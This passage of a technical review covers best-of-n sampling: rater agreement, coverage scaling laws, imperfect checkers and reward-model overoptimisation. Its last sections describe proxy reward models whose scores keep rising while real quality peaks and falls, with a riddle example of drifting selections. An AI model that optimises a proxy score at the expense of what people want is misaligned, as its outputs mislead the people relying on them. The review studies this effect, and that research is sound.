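### How much of the gap comes from the raters

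In the WebGPT study, two labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons. Disagreement between labellers pulls any win rate towards 50%, even if the selector is perfect, because labellers sometimes prefer the worse answer by mistake or have different tastes. The win rate also falls when the selector picks a worse answer.

A simple model shows how hard it is to separate the two. It assumes that the real quality of answers to one question follows a bell curve, and that each rater perceives the difference between two answers with an independent, normally distributed error. How often two raters agree on random pairs then determines the size of that error. The table gives the results for n = 64. The last column is the correlation between the selector's score and real quality that would produce the observed 68%.

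| Two raters agree on | Win rate of a perfect selector | Correlation that gives 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 98.5% | 0.28 |
| 73% | 94% | 0.34 |
| 65% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 84% | 0.50 |

When raters agree on 73% of pairs, their errors lower the best possible result by only 4 or 5 points, so most of the gap comes from the selector. However, if raters agree less often, the same win rate implies a better selector. A selector with a correlation of 0.50 would win 81% of the time with perfectly consistent raters, but only 68% with raters who agree on 60% of pairs.

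It is uncertain which row applies because agreement depends on which answers people compare. The 73% agreement for WebGPT covers answers from a mixture of models. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Each of the hardest pairs consisted of two varied samples from a single model, which is close to a best-of-n comparison.

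In every row of the table, the selector would agree with one rater on about 59% of random pairs. A weak selector with reliable raters can therefore produce the same data as a stronger selector with unreliable raters. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated judgments of the same pair.

Combining several raters reduces the error. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, tested a selector that picks from 15 versions of a chatbot answer containing an advertisement. Without seeing the selector's scores, five annotators each judged which advertisement people were more likely to click in 100 pairs. On average, a single annotator agreed with the selector on 86% of pairs, while the majority agreed with it on 92%. The selector and the pairs were the same, so the 6-point gain comes entirely from pooling the raters. Both figures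 measure agreement with the selector on pairs, not win rates over a single draw.

People who choose for themselves avoid disagreement with other people's tastes, although they can still be inconsistent.

### Human judgments from 2025 and 2026

The summarisation and WebGPT studies used models from the GPT-3 era, and both language models and reward models have improved greatly since. Recent studies with human judges confirm that selection still helps, but they provide little evidence of how the benefit changes as n grows.

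In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 translations of each text from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and selected one with a small model that estimates translation quality. For each model size, four bilingual annotators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 text segments at the smallest and largest n. The table gives the mean ratings.

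| Model parameters | Single answer | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference translations averaged 73.5. Selection helped every model, especially the weaker ones, perhaps because their translations varied more in quality. With 50 segments per size, small differences are unreliable, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's single answers scoring slightly below the 3-billion-parameter model's.

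Ratings at n = 1 and n = 1,024 don't show how quality changed in between, or whether it peaked before n = 1,024. Automatic measures differ on this. For English-to-Chinese translation with the smallest model, the first 8 answers provided 83% of the total gain on one learned measure, 72% on another and 56% on a third. Under the bell-curve pattern, the share would be 44%. On average across the major languages, scores based on matching words and characters peaked at about 16 to 32 answers and then declined slightly, while scores on the learned measures kept rising.

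The learned measures are not always trustworthy, either. For translations into Icelandic, their scores rose steadily with n even though many outputs contained words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Tan and colleagues did not collect human ratings for Icelandic.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned versions of the same models then produced 20 edits of each draft, and a reward model trained on expert edits picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked the reward model's pick against a random edit and the first draft, with three judging each set. The reward model's pick had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

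A rank of 1.58 out of three means that the winning edit beat the other two options about 71% of the time on average. This is close to WebGPT's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The researchers discarded any edit that the reward model scored below the draft, so the random edit had already passed a mild filter. It also came from the same pool as the winner, so a perfect selector's choice would never have lost to it.

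In the same study, the reward model was more reliable when the two texts' scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most half a point on the model's ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. As n grows, the top few candidates tend to have similar scores, so the choice among them is close to a guess.

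### Why human curves are rare

Detecting a small improvement takes many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that approximately 2.63/δ² judgments give a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, where δ is the true win rate minus 50%. People prefer best-of-64 to a single draw 68% of the time, so confirming that preference takes only about 80 judgments.

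Comparing neighbouring points on the curve takes many more judgments. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, WebGPT's best-of-64 would beat its best-of-16 just under 55% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 1,200 judgments, or 200 hours of work at ten minutes each. Best-of-128 would beat best-of-64 only 52% of the time, which takes about 6,500 judgments to detect. These figures exclude ties, which don't show which answer is better and are most common when the difference is small. A human-judged curve that looks flat at large n may therefore still be rising slowly, or already falling.

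Many recent studies use automated judges, which can handle far more comparisons than human raters. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models as selectors, each choosing from 16 answers per prompt. Its seven tests include AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge decides the win rate, and none uses new human ratings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated best-of-8 on 1,000 prompts, with 50 training runs for each selector and two other reward models as judges. Results like these have little random error, but a judge trained on similar preference data may share the selector's mistakes, and more comparisons don't remove that bias.

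## How do pass rates grow with the number of attempts?

If the selector is a perfect checker, the pass rate of best-of-n equals coverage, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct. On a single problem, coverage approaches 100% exponentially fast. Across a benchmark, it usually rises much more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems take far more attempts than the rest. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the pass rate levels off below 100%.

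### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than any of its problems

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the miss rate (1 minus coverage) after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

The average p across a benchmark's problems is not enough to predict how the score will grow with more attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. If p were 0.27 for every problem, coverage at 10 attempts would be 96%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates only 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, and it usually solves the easy ones in fewer than ten attempts, so the remaining attempts on those add little.

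Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation of the power law. Suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is roughly c·p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants. A smaller α means more very hard problems. The average miss rate is

1 − coverage = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ × (density at p) dp.

For large n, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which is negligible unless p is around 1/n or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, and substituting z = np gives

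1 − coverage ≈ c·n^(−α) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz = c·Γ(α)·n^(−α).

The gamma function Γ(α) is a constant here. After n attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/n, and their share of the benchmark shrinks like n^(−α). For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then α is 1 and the miss rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). That is about 9% after 10 attempts and about 1% after 100.

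If the miss rate falls as a power law, in proportion to n^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. That is 2 times as many for α = 1, 4 times for α = 0.5 and 16 times for α = 0.25. On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, each halving takes the same number of extra attempts, about two if p is 0.3.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation on answers to 128 MATH problems from Pythia, a family of small open models. The miss rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law. They also proved a converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the density of problems also follows one near p = 0.

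Not every benchmark has such a density. If very hard problems are rare enough, the average miss rate falls faster than any power of n, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a precise condition for this. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off at the fraction it can solve. These problems are difficult to identify, because the model also finds no correct answer to a problem with p = 1/100,000 in 99% of sets of 1,000 attempts.

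Extrapolating coverage beyond the measured n is therefore risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine only n moments of the distribution of p, even if the benchmark has unlimited problems. With one attempt per problem, a score of 27% could mean that p is 0.27 on every problem, or that the model always solves 27% of the problems and never solves the rest. Coverage at 10 attempts would be 96% in the first case and 27% in the second. Any forecast between these values depends on an assumed shape for the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues fit such a shape to the solve rates, and on synthetic data their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the coverage curve. Those data were generated to follow a power law, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on benchmarks that don't.

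The exponent also affects how to spend a budget across many problems. When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. If the model works on each problem until it succeeds, the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power α. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try every unsolved problem once, then repeat with those still unsolved. With a large enough supply of problems, the number solved this way grows in proportion to the budget.

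### Coverage at up to 10,000 attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the best-known measurements. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and competitive programming (CodeContests), and up to 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, where a model repairs real software.

| Model | Task | Coverage at small n | Coverage at large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (n = 100) | 98.44% (n = 10,000) |
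| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (n = 1) | 57% (n = 10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (n = 1) | 7.1% (n = 10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (n = 1) | 56% (n = 250) |

For Llama on MATH, the miss rate fell from 17.1% to 1.6%, an 11-fold reduction for 100 times as many attempts. The exponent α is therefore about 0.52, meaning that each halving of the miss rate took nearly four times as many attempts. But this estimate is imprecise because the score of 98.44% is 126 problems out of 128, which leaves only two unsolved.

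Gemma's successes are strongly concentrated on a few problems. If every problem had p = 0.0002, coverage at 10,000 attempts would be 86% instead of 7.1%. All eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues modelled coverage as exp(a·n^b), with a and b negative. When coverage is close to 100%, this means the miss rate falls approximately as a power of n. The formula fitted most of the curves well but fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

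Repeated attempts solved 56% of issues on SWE-bench Lite, well above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. They could also cost less than single attempts with a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of this coverage could come from luck. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that enough attempts will produce accidental successes on tasks with few possible answers. Pure guessing on four-option questions reaches 94% coverage in 10 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found more than 90% of them valid. Guessing therefore explains little of the coverage on GSM8K.

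Software tests sometimes accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same program, so a model with 250 attempts had many chances to pass by luck. The results were similar after those issues were removed. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, which would make measured coverage too low.

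### Newer models and harder problems

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Coverage grew more slowly than log n and seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every available run of every model raised it only to 57%. Earlier results had suggested that coverage rises in proportion to log n. This would happen if the problems' values of p were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in n would then add the same number of solved problems.

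A better model can exceed such a ceiling. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, including four that no earlier run of any model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 38% of that tier in a single run, the same share that the standard GPT-5.4 solved across ten runs.

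Different systems tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much pooling them raises coverage. Of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved, and 67 that fewer than 5% of the systems had resolved.

### Reinforcement learning can raise the first point and lower the last

Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This improves pass@1, the pass rate of a single attempt, but it can reduce the gain from repeated sampling.

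Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small n, but the base models overtook them as n grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at n = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the reversal. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts, the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one.

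*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports full pass-rate curves for Qwen2.5-7B before and after RLVR training, measured on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. The figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

| n | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
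| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The trained model's 15-point lead at n = 1 disappears by n = 256, where it trails by 0.8 points. That deficit is about the size of the variation between training runs, so these data are better evidence that the lead disappears than that training lowers coverage. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, the trained model was still a point ahead at n = 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a larger reversal for Qwen3-14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

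Zhou attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. The experiment drew eight answers per problem during training. For a problem the model solves on 1% of attempts, 92% of these groups contain no correct answer and so provide almost no direct training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct approach can disappear before training reinforces it.

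*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase or reduce coverage, depending on the training data, the benchmark and the base model. The change in coverage at n depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in n attempts, which have little effect on pass@1. In one case, training a Qwen3 model on mathematics increased coverage on a planning benchmark but reduced it on a mathematics competition, even though pass@1 on the competition rose.

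Changes to the training method can also preserve coverage. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where all eight of the base model's answers were wrong, and coverage at n = 256 rose to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher model's guidance to make selected problems solvable for the model, and raised coverage at 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning.

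### The plateau with an imperfect checker

Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the checker accepts none of the draws, the whole run fails. The checker accepts each draw with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), where the first term covers correct answers and the second covers wrong ones.

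Any accepted answer is correct with probability τp/s, however many others the checker accepts. At least one of n answers is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The pass rate is the product,

pass rate = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ),

which rises with n towards a plateau of τp/(τp + f(1 − p)). Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of models. The table uses p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

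| n | Coverage | Pass rate with this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% |

The plateau depends on the odds that a single draw is correct, p to 1 − p, which the checker multiplies by τ/f. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so the plateau is 69%. For a harder problem with p = 0.01, the same checker turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, so the plateau is only 8%. False acceptances therefore lower the plateau most on hard problems, which also need the most attempts.

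Reducing f, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, raises the plateau far more than increasing τ, the rate at which it accepts correct ones. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2), lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the plateau from 69% to 96%, while raising τ from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 71%. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer mainly means that more attempts are needed, because another correct answer may pass later.

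False acceptances matter less at small n because they lower the pass rate by at most n·f. If f is one in a thousand, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point. Iyengar checked 80,403 CodeContests programs with the problems' public tests, which rarely accept a wrong program, and scored them with the full tests. The pass rate on held-out problems rose from 2.9% with a budget of 4 to 15.3% with a budget of 256, counting one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model as 1. It was still rising at 256, the largest budget.

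Stopping at the first accepted answer doesn't lower the pass rate, because that answer is as likely to be correct as one chosen at random from all the accepted answers. In Iyengar's test, stopping early gave about the same pass rate with 5 to 25% less computation. These results apply to checkers that accept or reject answers. If the selector takes the highest-scoring answer, the pass rate's limit depends on how often the top-scoring answers are correct.

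### Flipping a checker's verdicts

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how a checker's errors affect best-of-32 sampling by adding errors deliberately. OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. An exact checker graded the answers, and Hou flipped a fixed share of its verdicts at random. Best-of-32 then used the altered verdicts to choose an answer to each question.

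| Verdicts flipped | Pass rate of best-of-32 | Share of the possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 57% |
| 30% | 29% | 14% |
| 50% | 21% | 0% |

A single answer was correct 21% of the time. Selecting answers with a checker did no better when half the checker's verdicts were flipped. It also scored 21% when the checker tested only the answer's format, because format is a poor indicator of correctness. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no checker, scored 45.5%, higher than selection with 30% of verdicts flipped.

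If every question were equally hard, the plateau formula with p = 0.21, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would give a pass rate of 70%, compared with the measured 53%. Unequal difficulty explains much of the difference. The plateau rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so easy questions raise the average pass rate less than hard questions lower it. In addition, 23% of the questions had no correct answer among the 32 attempts.

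Training was much less sensitive than selection to the same errors, because it averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on the few answers the checker accepts. When Hou used the checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped as the reward for reinforcement learning, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from an exact checker.

Repeating a check corrects random flips more easily than real mistakes. If each check had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of nine checks of the same answer would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But real AI judges tend to repeat their errors. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judge calls instead of one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed the pass rate. On GPQA, a set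 of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points at n = 64.

### Closing the gap without an exact checker

Many tasks have no reliable checker, and simple methods for choosing an answer without one stop improving early. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting levels off because more attempts only make it clearer which answer is most common, and a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but never wins the vote.

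A model can also check each answer by writing out its reasoning, but this takes computation that could instead generate more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these two uses of computation on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Majority voting levelled off at around 128 answers. The checking model needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to improve on its best result by 3.8%.

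Combining many weak checkers has worked better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built a system called Weaver from 33 reward models and AI judges. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage at 100 | Share of gap closed by Weaver |
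|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |

On average, majority voting closed 16% of the gap between the first answer's accuracy and coverage. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models reached 69.1% accuracy, barely above the first answer, so most of Weaver's gain comes from how it weights its checkers.

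Weaver first converts each checker's score into a vote to accept or reject, and discards the least reliable checkers. It then estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree. If two checkers make independent errors, then

P(both accept) = P(correct) × τ₁τ₂ + P(wrong) × f₁f₂,

where τ₁, f₁, τ₂ and f₂ are the two checkers' acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. The left side needs no correct labels, and a labelled 1% of the questions is enough to estimate P(correct). With many checkers there are enough such equations to estimate every rate. Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and returns the most probable one.

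The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because judges often accept the same wrong answers. The gain may also not carry over to other models and question sets. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to select among answers from an older model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 86 to 93%, well above the roughly 81% from AI judges. On a broader set of GPQA questions, it was about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46 to 49%.

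Running all 33 checkers on every answer takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

### Whether many attempts can rescue a weak model

Brown and colleagues found that a weak model given many attempts could outperform a much stronger model given one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this often fails when the checker is imperfect. The weak model's pass rate can't exceed the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts. If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than that share, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts.

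They tested the argument on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs, and much more extensive tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Several of these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Scoring with the original tests alone would have hidden this, because every accepted program would have counted as correct. The same concern applies to Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench result, which relied on the same tests for both selecting and scoring programs.

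Iyengar's figures for HumanEval are consistent with this, even though the chance that a wrong program passes the original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These figures are values of f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that a passing answer is wrong. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and a strong one p = 0.9, with these values of f and τ = 1. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

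The argument doesn't apply to a proof checker such as Lean, which never accepts an invalid proof. With f = 0, the plateau is 100% for any problem the model can solve at all, so a weak model is limited only by the number of attempts it needs. How often this helps depends on how many tasks have such a checker.

If returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing, the best number of attempts can be small even when we ignore the computation they use. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, −c to a wrong one, and 0 to no answer. For a single problem, the expected value is the chance that the checker accepts an answer times q − c(1 − q), where q is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise this chance, so they help if q is above c/(1 + c) and hurt if it is below. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%.

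Over a whole benchmark, the average value therefore rises and then falls. The model solves easy problems within a few attempts, mostly correctly, and later acceptances come from harder problems where q is lower. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested. When the penalty for wrong answers was high enough, the best number was zero. The size of the effect varies between models, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. The share of wrong programs rose sharply with n for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, whose best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for wrong answers was low.

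## At what n does choosing by a learned reward model start to hurt?

As n grows, the reward model's average score for the chosen answer can only rise, but the answer's real quality may peak and then fall. The n at which this happens varies widely between reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found the peak near 400 answers for a model that checked school mathematics. In 2026 Gui and colleagues found few declines among current reward models within 32 to 256 answers. But on one set of programming tasks, three reward models did worse than a single draw at every n above 1.

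### Gao and colleagues' experiment

The most detailed curves come from Gao and colleagues, whose gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Their experiment had four steps.

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one.
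3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Each proxy chose the best of n new answers, and the gold model scored the choice.

Gold reward first rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for √KL, the researchers found that the gold curves followed a simple formula:

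gold reward = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink as selection increases. Both depend on the proxy. If β were zero, gold reward would grow in proportion to √KL, as the proxy score roughly does.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing data would be. However, the test was less demanding than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because d rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

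### Finding the peak

The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence at the peak is therefore α²/(4β²) nats, and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak, not the peak's height.) For large n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the peak is at about

n = e^(1 + α²/(4β²)).

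If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (illustrative values, not measured ones), the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers.

| n | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 98% |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 98% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 93% |

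The curve is very flat around its peak, so a d that is 20% too high or too low loses only 4% of the peak gain. Twelve answers give three quarters of that gain, and about 50 give 90%. Going far past the peak mostly wastes computation in this example, since best-of-60,000 is about as good as best-of-80. Gold reward returns to the level of a single draw only at d = α/β, where KL is four times its value at the peak. With these numbers, that would take about 200 billion answers.

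The n at the peak is very sensitive to α and β because it grows exponentially with the square of α/β. With α still at 1, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak from 1,400 answers to about 150, and lowering β to 0.15 moves it to about 180,000. The height of the peak changes much less, to 1.0 when β is 0.25 and 1.67 when β is 0.15. A small error in estimating the curve can therefore make the estimate of the best n wrong by a factor of ten or more while reducing quality only slightly.

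*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* derives a similarly sensitive formula for tasks with right and wrong answers. It covers the case where right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread of scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the turning point is near n = e^(g²/(2h²)), where g is the gap between the averages and h is the difference between the spreads. With g = 1, reducing h from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the turning point from about 260 answers to about 3,000.

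### Larger reward models, more data and larger language models

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the language model and the 90,000 comparisons fixed. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains diminished more slowly. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert says that gold reward starts to fall later and falls more gently with larger proxies. The trends are regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

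More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 training comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same data lowered it to 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so adding new comparisons helped more than training longer on the same ones.

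Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data, but they did not reach the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be specific to the setup. They also found that α and β varied less regularly with data than with proxy size.

One hypothesis is that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under best-of-n selection, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. Gold rewards at n = 1,000 weakly supported it. If it is right, developers could judge how far they can raise n by measuring held-out loss, which takes little compute.

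*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of data at an n that people use in practice. The experiment put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and measured how much of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. The proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and two reward models with 8 billion parameters each supplied the gold scores.

| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Share of the proxy gain missing from gold reward at n = 64 |
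|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 17% |

Selected answers would be worse than single draws only if the share were above 100%. Even the proxies with the least data were far below that at n = 64. But these shares only compare best-of-64 with a single draw, so gold reward could have peaked at a smaller n.

The size of the language model had less effect on where the peak fell. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and so at almost the same n. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. A second proxy gave similar results. On this evidence, a developer who switches to a larger language model can expect less benefit from selection but about the same limit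 on n, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### What a gold model leaves out

In a summary of the paper, Gao and colleagues distinguish three gaps between a reward model and what people want. A reward model is less reliable on answers unlike its training data, it doesn't fit its training labels perfectly, and those labels may not reflect what people want. The experiment covers only the first two gaps because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. They think the third gap may account for most of the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

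The paper's one worked example of the problem uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The usual solution is a sponge. A proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answers.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
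| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

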